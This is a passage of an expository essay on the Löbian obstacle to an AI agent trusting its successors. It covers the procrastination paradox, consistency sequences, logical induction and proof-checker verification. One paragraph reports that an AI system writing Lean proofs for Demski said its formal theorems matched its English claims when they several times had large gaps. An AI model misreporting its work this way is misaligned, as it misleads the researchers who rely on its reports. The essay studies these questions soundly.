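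2. ZFC can reproduce step 1, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by calculation. By step 2, ZFC would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Since we assumed that ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent too.
4. T₀ is consistent and proves Con(T₁), so T₁ is consistent, and by the same reasoning so are T₂, T₃ and all the others.
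5. The extra axiom of each Tₙ is therefore true. If the axioms of PA are true as well, every Tₙ is sound.

Someone who accepts PA may not want to rely on the consistency of ZFC. Fallenstein notes that the trick also works if the condition refers to contradictions in T₀ instead of ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the finite stages of Turing's sequence, so that stage would be inconsistent too. Anyone who believes that all these stages are consistent should therefore believe that every theory in the endless sequence starting with T₀ is consistent.

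Each Tₙ proves all the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ and also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. Each successor therefore proves fewer theorems than its predecessor, but none is as weak as PA. Every system in the sequence proves the consistency of PA, of PA + Con(PA), and of every later finite stage. Fallenstein adds that if we measure each system by an ordinal, as logicians often do, the ordinal cannot increase along the sequence or keep decreasing forever, so it must eventually stay the same.

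One commenter objected that such a sequence is pointless, because T₀ proves everything the later systems prove, so an agent could use T₀ for everything. Fallenstein replied that an agent using T₀ can build an agent that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀.

### Goals that the endless chain can serve

Each Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so a parent reasoning in Tₙ can trust Tₙ₊₁ only for Π1 sentences. The parent's argument therefore requires "if b, then G" to be a Π1 sentence, which it is if the goal G is Π1 and a calculation can check whether the successor takes action b. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming a calculation could determine whether the world has survived up to any given time.

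Fallenstein and Soares show that the sequence can also serve some score-maximising goals. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point at each moment, and later points count for less, so that its possible total is finite. If the points and their weights are computable, "plan A is at least as good as plan B" is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. To test it, we choose a time, add up what A has earned by then, and add the most it could still earn afterwards. If A is at least as good as B, this sum is never less than what B has earned by any time. If A is worse, the sum is less than what B has earned for some choice of times, which gives a checkable counterexample.

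A goal such as "someone eventually presses this button" is a Σ1 sentence, so the consistency of the successor's system isn't enough for it.

### The button that every agent leaves to its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own sequence, which Fallenstein later adapted, was meant to provide full trust. It attaches the same condition about ZFC, but to uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ instead of Con(Tₙ₊₁). The systems are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound, because every one of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add Con(ZFC) to each of them:

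1. Tₙ + Con(ZFC) proves that the condition holds for n, so it trusts Tₙ₊₁.
2. If Tₙ₊₁ + Con(ZFC) were inconsistent, Tₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent. By step 1, ZFC would then really be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(ZFC). So Tₙ + Con(ZFC) proves that Tₙ₊₁ + Con(ZFC) is consistent.
3. PA can prove that steps 1 and 2 work for every n. By the argument from Löb's theorem, all the enlarged systems are inconsistent, which means that every Tₙ refutes Con(ZFC).

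Replacing the condition about ZFC with a better one cannot solve the problem. If each system in an endless sequence of extensions of PA proves the next one sound, then every system in the sequence has only non-standard models, so none of them is sound. Yudkowsky calls this result the Procrastination Theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox* and credits it to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

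Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the underlying problem with an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed at some time. At each moment the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice again with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed if it waits longer. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

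We can turn this story into a proof of the theorem by giving each moment its own agent. Agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it. For simplicity, suppose the agents always find such a proof if there is one. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us define agents whose behaviour depends on proofs about one another.

1. T₀ proves that agent 1 either presses the button or does not. If it does, some agent after agent 0 presses the button.
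2. If agent 1 does not press it, then T₁ proves that some agent after agent 1 does. T₀ trusts T₁, so it concludes that this is true.
3. In both cases, some agent after agent 0 presses the button. T₀ has now proved this, so agent 0 leaves the button alone.
4. The same argument works in every Tₙ, so no agent ever presses the button. Every Tₙ has therefore proved a false sentence.

The proof assumes that a program can generate the sequence of systems. Agents meet this assumption, since each one has to write its successor's code.

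If all the agents reason in ZFC, the Löbian obstacle prevents this failure. An agent cannot prove that its successor's conclusions are true, so it cannot use this argument to justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any way around the Löbian obstacle must avoid reintroducing the procrastination paradox.

A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether there is a problem to solve. Each agent leaves the button for the next one to press, and their reasoning never reaches an agent that presses it. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, there is a last agent, and the button gets pressed. This is correct, but a countdown limits the number of successors, just as the levels above PA do.

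A forum commenter, jessicata, agrees that the problem is each agent leaving the button to its successor forever, and suggests that discounting the future may help. If pressing the button is worth slightly less at each later moment, then waiting is always worse than pressing it now, and no sound system can prove otherwise. Fallenstein's sequence can also handle discounted goals, but these may not be the goals we want. The commenter asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies could be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who thinks no finite time is long enough cannot express what they want as a discounted goal.

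### How much trust can an endless chain carry?

Logicians had already studied such sequences without any agents in mind. Łełyk and Walsh recount that Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could generate an endless sequence of consistent systems in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, even if all the systems are sound extensions of PA. Fallenstein's sequence is another example. However, the argument from Löb's theorem shows that PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that every system proves the next one consistent.

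Albert Visser constructed a computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA in which each system proves uniform reflection for the next. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce his result with a condition much like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, but theirs requires that no number *up to* n codes a contradiction in ZF. Visser's systems are not even 1-consistent, so they prove false Σ1 sentences.

The levels of n-consistency lie between consistency and full soundness. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) found that there is an endless computable sequence of systems in which each is 1-consistent and proves the next 1-consistent, but that no such sequence exists for 2-consistency.

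| What each system proves about the next | Can a computable sequence of this kind be endless? | A goal that needs this much trust |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | yes, even if all the systems are sound | "nobody ever presses the button" |
| 1-consistency | yes, with systems that are all 1-consistent | "somebody presses the button" |
| 2-consistency | only if the systems are not 2-consistent | "from some time on, nobody presses the button" |

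For extensions of PA, the button argument already rules out a sequence of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next 2-consistent. "Some later agent presses the button" means that for some later m, no number codes a certain proof in Tₘ, which is a Σ2 sentence. Each system therefore needs to trust the next only for Σ2 sentences, which is equivalent to proving it 2-consistent. Every system then proves a false Σ2 sentence, so none of them is 2-consistent.

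The sequence for 1-consistency needs a different condition from Fallenstein's, which would produce false Σ1 theorems here too, because the argument that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's systems prove ZFC inconsistent used trust only for Σ1 sentences. Łełyk and Walsh start with a strong system that is sound for Σ1 sentences. Their condition for n is roughly that every Σ1 sentence with a proof in that system coded by a number up to n is true. Since these sentences are true, Tₙ can confirm each of them by calculation, though this may take extremely long. For 2-consistency, the condition would have to be about Σ2 sentences, which calculation cannot confirm in general.

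With a sequence for 1-consistency, agents can pursue the goal of pressing the button if each has a time limit for finding proofs. We can then compute whether any given agent presses the button, so "some later agent presses the button" becomes a Σ1 sentence. All the systems are sound for Σ1 sentences, so if an agent proves this sentence, it is true. If every agent waited, their proofs would be false, so eventually an agent fails to prove the sentence within its time limit and presses the button itself.

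Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether an endless sequence for 2-consistency could exist if we allowed more complicated sequences, such as those a program could generate using a device that decides whether any given program stops. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how we describe the sequence. If a formula picks out each system's axioms directly, such a sequence exists. If the description must supply a program that lists each system's axioms, and each system can prove that the next has such a program, no such sequence exists. The difference arises because a system can prove what the next system is if the sequence is computable, but may be unable to if it is not. Real agents could not use the sequence that does exist, because no program can generate it.

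For a still stronger kind of soundness, there is no endless sequence of any complexity. Π¹₁ sentences begin with "for every set of numbers" and then make an arithmetical claim about the set. Pakhomov and Walsh consider extensions of ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that has the same arithmetical theorems as PA. They prove that there is no endless sequence of such systems in which each is sound for Π¹₁ sentences and proves that the next is too. In outline, the proof is as follows:

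1. Let D be the statement that there is such a sequence, and suppose that D is true. Call the first system T₀.
2. If we remove T₀, the remaining systems still form a sequence in which each proves the next sound. T₀ cannot refute the statement that this shorter sequence exists, because a system that is sound for Π¹₁ sentences never refutes a true statement of the form "there is a set such that...".
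3. T₀ also proves that the first system of the shorter sequence is sound. So T₀ + D is consistent, and since T₀ extends ACA₀, ACA₀ + D is consistent too.
4. ACA₀ + D can reproduce this argument, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so ACA₀ refutes D.

Because every descent must end, each of these systems has a rank, an ordinal that measures how far one can descend from it. Walsh reports that for most systems this rank equals the ordinal logicians already used to measure their strength. Pakhomov and Walsh offer the result to explain why the systems that mathematicians develop for their own sake never form an endless descent, whereas artificial ones can. The result also means that agents that demanded this much trust in their successors could form only finite chains.

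### Proving safety for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had another proposal, called parametric polymorphism, which lets every agent in the chain use the same system. Add to PA a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some natural number, without any axiom that specifies which. Call the enlarged system K, and for each formula φ give it this further axiom:

If κ > 0, then for every n, if K proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

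The agent takes an action only if it can prove in K that the action is safe for κ steps, meaning nothing bad happens in those steps. Suppose it wants to build a successor that also uses K and follows the same rule.

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about and nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0 and the successor does b, then K proves that b is safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, b is safe for κ − 1 steps.
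3. Building the successor takes one step. If the parent can prove that this step is safe, then building the successor is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) steps, which is κ.

K is consistent, because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 5. Then all the theorems of K are also true when κ is 5, which is what the new axioms mean when κ is 6. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ. So if K proves that an action is safe for κ steps, it is safe for any number of steps. The designers can therefore conclude that the agents will never cause harm, although each agent proves only that its own action is safe for κ steps.

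The main drawback is that the agent knows too little about κ. K cannot prove that κ > 0, since its axioms also hold when κ is 0. If a successor reports a proof of an arithmetical sentence that does not mention κ, the parent can accept the sentence only by assuming that κ > 0. If K could prove that assumption, it would trust itself and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. The agent also cannot prove that a ten-step project will be complete within κ steps. The method therefore suits goals of avoiding something better than goals of getting something done.

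In a later variant, the agent has a device that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?", and it can use the answers as assumptions in its proofs. The device always answers yes, so the agent can assume that κ is greater than ten, or than a million, when it needs to. But the agent believes that κ is a particular number, so it wrongly believes that the device would answer no for a large enough n. It is also unclear what κ would represent to the agent, since nothing in the world corresponds to it.

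## Does reasoning with probabilities change the answer?

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons the same way it does. People rarely require proof when they hire an engineer; they hire her because she is probably right. An agent that chooses the action with the best expected result could approve a successor for the same reason.

Suppose such an agent has a plan with a 0.60 chance of achieving its goal. It can instead build a successor that is sure to find and carry out some plan to which the successor gives at least a 0.90 chance of working, though the agent cannot foresee which plan. The agent should still build the successor if it accepts that any plan b has at least a 0.90 chance of working, given that the successor chooses b and gives it at least that chance. This condition plays the role that "if T′ proves it, then it is true" played for the agents that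 needed proofs. *Evidence*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, studies a principle of this kind, called Trust, and shows that it holds exactly when evidence makes beliefs more accurate and decisions wiser.

### Why Löb's proof breaks down

Let □φ now mean "the probability of φ is at least 0.9". Löb's proof relied on the condition that if □A and □(if A then B), then □B. This condition now fails. Take ten equally likely cases, where A is false only in the first and B is false only in the first two. A has probability 0.9. "If A then B" is false only in the second case, so it also has probability 0.9. But B has probability 0.8, and each further inference can lower the probability a little more.

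Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit him with this observation but add that he did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve a successor.

It is not enough that no theorem prevents a probabilistic reasoner from trusting a system. If PA is sound, then PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) are both consistent, so someone who is certain of PA's axioms can give Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1 without violating the laws of probability. We could build a reasoner that starts at 0.95 and stays there. It would violate no theorem, but its confidence would give no one else a reason to believe Con(PA). We also need to know whether a reasoner can hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities without contradicting itself, and whether its confidence in a system depends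 on how that system behaves.

Self-reference still causes trouble if the reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly. Gödel's method supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability I give to G is less than 1/2". If the reasoner gives G a probability less than 1/2, it is certain that it does so, and must therefore give G probability 1, which is a contradiction. If it gives G at least 1/2, it is certain of that, and must therefore give G probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

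### Certainty up to a small error

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to weaken the demand. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system gives to φ, and let the system's language contain a symbol for P, so that it can form sentences about its own probabilities. Their reflection scheme requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

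If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is thus certain of each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but it may not be certain of the exact value.

The sentence G no longer leads to a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and so it would be certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 0.6, it would similarly be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. So P(G) must be 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.499 and 0.501, but it assigns a probability of only 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

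The four proved that for any consistent theory of a suitable kind, there are coherent probabilities that give every axiom probability 1 and obey the scheme for all sentences, including those about P. Their proof matches each candidate assignment of probabilities with the set of coherent assignments that would describe it correctly, in the sense of the scheme. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some candidate belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly.

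The scheme has several limits, and G shows two of them. First, the system cannot be certain that its own probabilities are coherent and obey the scheme. If it were, it could use the reasoning above to conclude that P(G) is exactly 1/2. It would then be certain that G is false and give it probability 0, even though P(G) is 1/2.

Second, the system gives probability 0 to the ordinary natural numbers. If 1/2 in the definition of G is replaced with 0.99, then P(G) is 0.99, so the system gives probability 0.99 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.99. If P(G) is below 0.99, it must fall short by at least 1/n for some number n. But for each particular n, the system is certain that P(G) does not fall short by that much. Only structures with extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers can satisfy all of this, so these structures get a probability of at least 0.99. The same argument works for 0.999 and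 so on, so the ordinary numbers must have probability 0. PA + ¬Con(PA), which is ω-inconsistent, has the same defect. Benja Fallenstein later showed that the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for the next one to press, also affects this probabilistic logic.

The third limit is practical, because no program can compute such probabilities, even approximately. If one could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each sentence or its negation to PA, always choosing one that is not too improbable given the earlier choices. This would produce a consistent system that settles every sentence and whose axioms a program could list. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, rules out such a system.

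### Logical induction

A reasoner with limited computing time needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or refuted. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for such a reasoner, the logical induction criterion, and an algorithm that meets it. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

A logical inductor can be pictured as a market that opens every day and trades shares in sentences of arithmetic. A share pays 1 if its sentence turns out to be true, and its price on day n, between 0 and 1, is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, an ordinary theorem prover derives consequences of some axioms, such as those of PA, and publishes a few more every day. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* explains that the inductor takes in the prover's output and assigns probabilities to sentences the prover has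 not yet settled.

A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. The criterion, as stated in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), is that no trader that runs in polynomial time and has bounded risk can make an unbounded profit. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. To measure risk and profit, we value a trader's shares in every outcome that the prover has not yet excluded. The trader beats the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit in all of these outcomes while its gains in some of them grow without limit.

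The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues note that this argument assumes a bookmaker who sees all the logical consequences of what he knows. No real reasoner could be safe from him, since he would already know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The criterion only requires a reasoner to be safe from bookmakers who can find their bets quickly.

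### How an inductor comes to believe in consistency

Let the prover work in PA, and assume that PA is consistent. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the price on day n of the sentence

"no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1 as n increases. They proved the same for any other consistent system whose theorems a program can list, including systems much stronger than PA. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts from the axioms of PA will come to believe that ZFC has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols.

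Suppose ZFC is consistent, but on infinitely many days the price of that day's sentence is 0.95 or less. A trader can buy one share at that price. The sentence concerns only finitely many strings, so PA can prove it by checking them all, and the prover will eventually publish the proof. The share is then worth 1, so the trader has made at least 0.05 and can buy again. It never risks more than 0.95 at a time, and its profits have no limit. The criterion forbids this, so there can be only finitely many such days.

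The inductor's price gets close to 1 before the prover finishes checking. If f(n) is an exponential tower of n 2s, checking every proof of that length takes vastly longer than n days, so the prover has checked only much shorter proofs by then. From those, the inductor has learned that bets on a contradiction in ZFC lose. If ZFC did contain a contradiction, the prover would eventually find it, and the price would fall to 0.

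A reasoner who starts from a weak system can come to trust a stronger one this way, which it could not do by proof. The inductor's confidence comes from having found no contradictions, as does much of working mathematicians' confidence. This will not persuade anyone who, like Levy, rejects inductive evidence in mathematics.

The confidence is also in a narrower claim than Con(ZFC). If ZFC has a contradiction but the shortest proof of one is a googolplex symbols long, a price close to 1 may be all that anyone ever sees. The theorem also gives no day by which the price must pass 0.9. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that one can change the prices in any way on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so an inductor could give absurd prices for its first billion days.

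The price of Con(PA) itself never approaches 1. The prover can settle each day's sentence above because it concerns finitely many proofs, but Con(PA) concerns all proofs, and PA never proves it. Suppose its price did approach 1, so that the price of ¬Con(PA) approached 0. A trader could spend 1/2 on ¬Con(PA) once the price was below 1/4, then 1/4 once it was below 1/16, then 1/8 once it was below 1/64, and so on. It would spend less than 1 in total, but it would get at least 2 shares, then 4 more, then 8 more, and so on. Since the prover never excludes ¬Con(PA), all these shares could still pay out. So the price settles somewhere below 1, like the credence of 0.957 that an endless search could not raise.

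The prover's axioms also matter. If the prover works in PA + ¬Con(PA) instead, the inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols will still approach 1 for every f, because each of these sentences is true and the prover will confirm it. But the inductor's probability that PA has a contradiction will also approach 1, because ¬Con(PA) is an axiom. If the prover's axioms are inconsistent, any prices satisfy the criterion, because the prover will eventually exclude every outcome, and after that no trader can make a profit.

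### An inductor's trust in its later beliefs

An inductor can also have beliefs about its own future prices. The 2016 self-trust theorem is roughly that its price for φ today, given that its price for φ on some later day will be above 0.90, is at least about 0.90. The same holds for other values, and the approximation improves over time.

Trading also explains this result. Suppose that today the market sells a bet on φ for 0.70, with the money returned if the price of φ on day 1,000 is not above 0.90. If the price is above 0.90 on day 1,000, a trader that bought the bet can sell φ for at least 0.20 more than it paid. Otherwise it gets its money back. The trader does not need to know whether φ is true. If opportunities like this kept appearing, it would make an unlimited profit.

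The parent in the opening example needed this condition, with the inductor's later self in place of the successor. The condition avoids the trouble with G by not drawing a sharp line at 0.90. A price slightly above the threshold counts only in part, so a sentence cannot be used to exploit the difference between just above and just below. For sentences like G, which refer to the inductor's own price on the same day, the price approaches 1/2, as in the 2013 scheme.

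The result is an advance on proof-based agents, since by Löb's theorem PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. But the result covers only a single reasoner that keeps its method and gets more time, not a successor with a different prover or way of setting prices. It also does not show that the later beliefs are good, since the inductor that works in PA + ¬Con(PA) trusts its later self just as much.

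### Could a heuristic argument support Con(ZFC)?

The inductor extrapolates from proofs that people or machines have checked. Mathematicians also have arguments that fall short of proof but give a reason why a statement should be true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could weigh such arguments, and whether it could then find one for Con(ZFC) that needs no axioms beyond ZFC.

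The main example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 2 is also prime. A number near N is prime with a chance of about 1 in ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, both are prime with a chance of about 1 in (ln N)² when x is near N. The sum of these chances is infinite, so we expect infinitely many pairs. We may have to revise this conclusion if we learn more about the numbers. By the same calculation, we would expect infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, with probability 1, until we noticed that one of the two numbers is always even.

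A heuristic estimator, in their sense, is a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and outputs a best guess at the statement's probability. A new argument can raise or lower the guess. They list properties that an estimator should have but know of no program that has them all.

They think an estimator should, by default, consider any set of axioms almost surely inconsistent, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. They add that the counting behind this is not entirely clear. The estimator would have to find something in the structure of ZFC that explains why it might be an exception.

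One candidate is the way set theorists build up sets, starting with simple ones and repeatedly forming unions and sets of all subsets. A collection that contains the whole numbers and is closed under a few such operations satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. If the process goes far enough to produce such a collection, ZFC is consistent. ZFC can describe the process but, if ZFC is consistent, cannot prove that the process goes far enough. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that these operations cannot reach from smaller ones, would imply that it does. Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether an estimator should find such a cardinal plausible.

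Their other candidate is an estimator that trusts itself. If it learns that there *exists* a good argument for X, it already raises its estimate for X, without waiting to see the argument. Such an estimator might reason as follows:

1. For any finite set of ZFC's axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent. ZFC can also prove the general fact that there is always such a proof.
2. The existence of a proof is persuasive, so each finite set of axioms is almost surely consistent.
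3. The finite sets can be listed one by one, and if each item on a list has probability 1, so does the whole list. So almost surely they are all consistent.
4. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms. So ZFC is almost surely consistent.

Steps 1 and 4 are ordinary mathematics, and Artemov's proofs of consistency, which handle one derivation at a time, start from similar facts. Step 2 is the new element. A logical system that infers A from "I can prove A" is inconsistent, as in the example of the mathematician with the endless chain of advisors. Christiano and colleagues think that an estimator may avoid this problem. It treats the existence of an argument for X as a reason to believe X, which other reasons can outweigh. It does not give a high probability to "if there is an argument for X, then X", the conditional that Löb's theorem is about.

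This difference is plausible, but nobody can test it without an estimator, and the three describe this part of their paper as speculation that most readers should skip. Even if the argument worked, "almost surely" would mean less than it seems to. The estimator was just as sure about the primes x and x + 1. Its probabilities leave out the chance that someone will point to a connection it has missed, which is what a doubter of Con(ZFC) worries about. The three also remark that if ZFC were inconsistent, one could find convincing arguments for any claim.

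### When an expected-utility agent keeps its design

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of action rather than belief. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first does not prefer to do so. Unlike trust in the formal sense, this involves no reflection principle or proof. An agent's properties "tile" when its earlier self trusts its later self to keep them. Demski and colleagues hope that theorems about abstract agents can eventually help explain when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

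Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it is in. Its policy is a table with one action for every possible observation. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each entry separately, while the later UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once to maximise expected utility.

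In this model, self-modification is an action that overwrites other entries in the table. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could behave the same way by pretending to solder today and then choosing to turn left tomorrow. The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects expected utility. Under that assumption, for every policy that includes rewiring there is an equally good one that does not, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses every action in advance, so no earlier self has to rely on a later one.

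UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it arises, so its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself. The second theorem therefore assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate in this way, and the authors admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

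The third theorem spreads the burden over five assumptions:

- Each self-modification overwrites exactly one other entry, and does not replace it with a further self-modification.
- Overwriting an entry is exactly as good as pretending to do so when the entry already has the new content.
- The agent is certain that it will always take the action with the highest expected utility, although it may not know which action that is.
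- It expects the outcome of choosing the best action to be at least as good as the best outcome it can calculate for any particular action.
- It is certain that the best choice in one situation, taken alone, is also the best choice to combine with its best unmodified choice in another.

An invented example shows how the assumptions work together. In the morning, the robot considers rewiring itself to take the coast road in the afternoon, and expects a utility of 7. By the second assumption, pretending to rewire itself and then taking the coast road is also worth 7. The best combination of a morning action without rewiring and an afternoon action is worth at least that much, say 8. By the fourth assumption, letting the afternoon self pick its part of the best combination is worth at least 8, even if the morning self can't tell what it will pick. By the fifth and third assumptions, the afternoon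 self will do this anyway. So some morning action without rewiring is worth at least 8, and the robot has no reason to rewire itself.

The morning self approves the afternoon self without predicting its action, which proof-based agents could do only for a weaker successor. This result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Real reasoners don't have that kind of knowledge. Demski and colleagues also dislike that the agent must calculate expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like the 2013 scheme. The first assumption excludes changes that set off an endless series of further changes. They doubt that any realistic theorem could cover such changes for an agent that learns, since the agent would never see how they turned out.

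They would like to replace the ideal probabilities with a logical inductor, but combining an inductor with an updateless agent raises two problems. An updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for what it will believe later, but a sentence listing all the probabilities an inductor assigns on a given day is far longer than any sentence it assigns a probability to that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second problem. They offer conjectures for the rest.

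None of the five assumptions requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate or its goals to be good. A robot that is almost certain that PA is inconsistent can satisfy them all, and will see no reason to rewire itself to change that belief. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will keep its design, but whether we should want it to depends on what the design is.

### Later work on trust between learners

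Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) no longer treats self-modifications as a special class of actions with certain effects. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its later reasoning. This is more realistic because a robot can damage its circuits by walking into the rain as well as by using a soldering iron. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement. He wrote in online notes (abramdemski, 2025) that it grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of an updateless agent might communicate, and that his first proof sketch was wrong.

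These theorems do not address the danger that a first change may be good and still be little evidence about the next. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that this can happen with improvement, in a model of agents that propose changes to their own code. It constructs two cases that are identical in everything measurable at the first update, which passes its test and raises the expected reward in both. The next update raises the reward again in one case, but no later update makes a difference in the other.

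Demski has since set aside the refinements of decision theory. The research-programme page *Abram Demski* describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. This goes beyond the self-trust theorem, which covers only an inductor's trust in its future self.

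In a 2026 post, *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski reports on this work with Anson Berns. They take their test of trustworthiness from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper on when to defer to someone else's probabilities, and restate it in terms of inductors. Berns has looked mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones. Demski lists several gaps in the model. For example, it ignores the possibility that a prediction might make itself true, and its agents do not reason updatelessly.

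The results are also provisional because an AI system wrote most of the proofs. It checked them in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, but at the time of the post Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had asked the system whether the statements matched what it had claimed in English, and had several times found large gaps. He observes that Lean rejects invalid arguments, but that it is easy to make a theorem provable by adding assumptions, and that Lean cannot check whether a formal model fits the world.

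## What does verifying one proof checker with another establish?

Demski's use of Lean depends on Lean working correctly. Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows the rules of a formal system. Proof checkers can have bugs, so researchers have used them to verify other proof checkers, and sometimes used a checker to verify a model of itself.

Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) gives two reasons for doubting a theorem that a checker has accepted. The logic may be inconsistent, in which case even a flawless checker will accept proofs of false statements. Or the checker may be faulty and accept a proof that breaks the logic's rules.

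These doubts call for different kinds of proof. Let W be the system whose rules the checker should follow. The claim that the checker accepts only correct proofs in W is a Π1 sentence, because a calculation can test any particular run. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out a proof of this claim, even in W itself. Weaver's machine M, for example, could prove that its assistant worked correctly. If another system S proves the claim, we can accept it as long as we believe that S is consistent. By contrast, a proof that W is consistent has to come from a stronger system.

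### Small kernels

Proof checkers are usually large programs, because they also help people search for proofs and write them in readable notation. Designers try to ensure that errors in most of this code do no harm. A checker satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it can output complete proofs that a much simpler program can check. Users then need to trust only the simple program.

Another design takes its name from LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. In this design, the programming language treats theorems as a protected type of data that only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create. The code that searches for proofs can call the kernel's functions in any order, so a mistake in that code may prevent it from finding a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. Harrison's HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines.

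A person can read 400 lines closely and still miss an error. Harrison recalls that earlier provers of the same family sometimes failed to rename variables. For example, the statement "for every x there is a y different from x" is true of the natural numbers. Replacing x with y without renaming anything gives "there is a y different from y", which is false. A correct kernel first changes the original y to a new letter.

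Harrison also mentions an error in the logic itself, which let users define a constant using a type variable that did not appear in the constant's type. For example, someone could define c as "the type α has only one element", where α stands for any type. This makes c true if α is a type with one element and false if α is the type of truth values.

### HOL Light verified in HOL Light

HOL Light implements higher-order logic (HOL), which sorts objects into types. There is a type of truth values, a type of "individuals", and for any two types a type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison used HOL Light to prove two theorems:

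- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an added axiom, which he calls I, proves that all of HOL is consistent.

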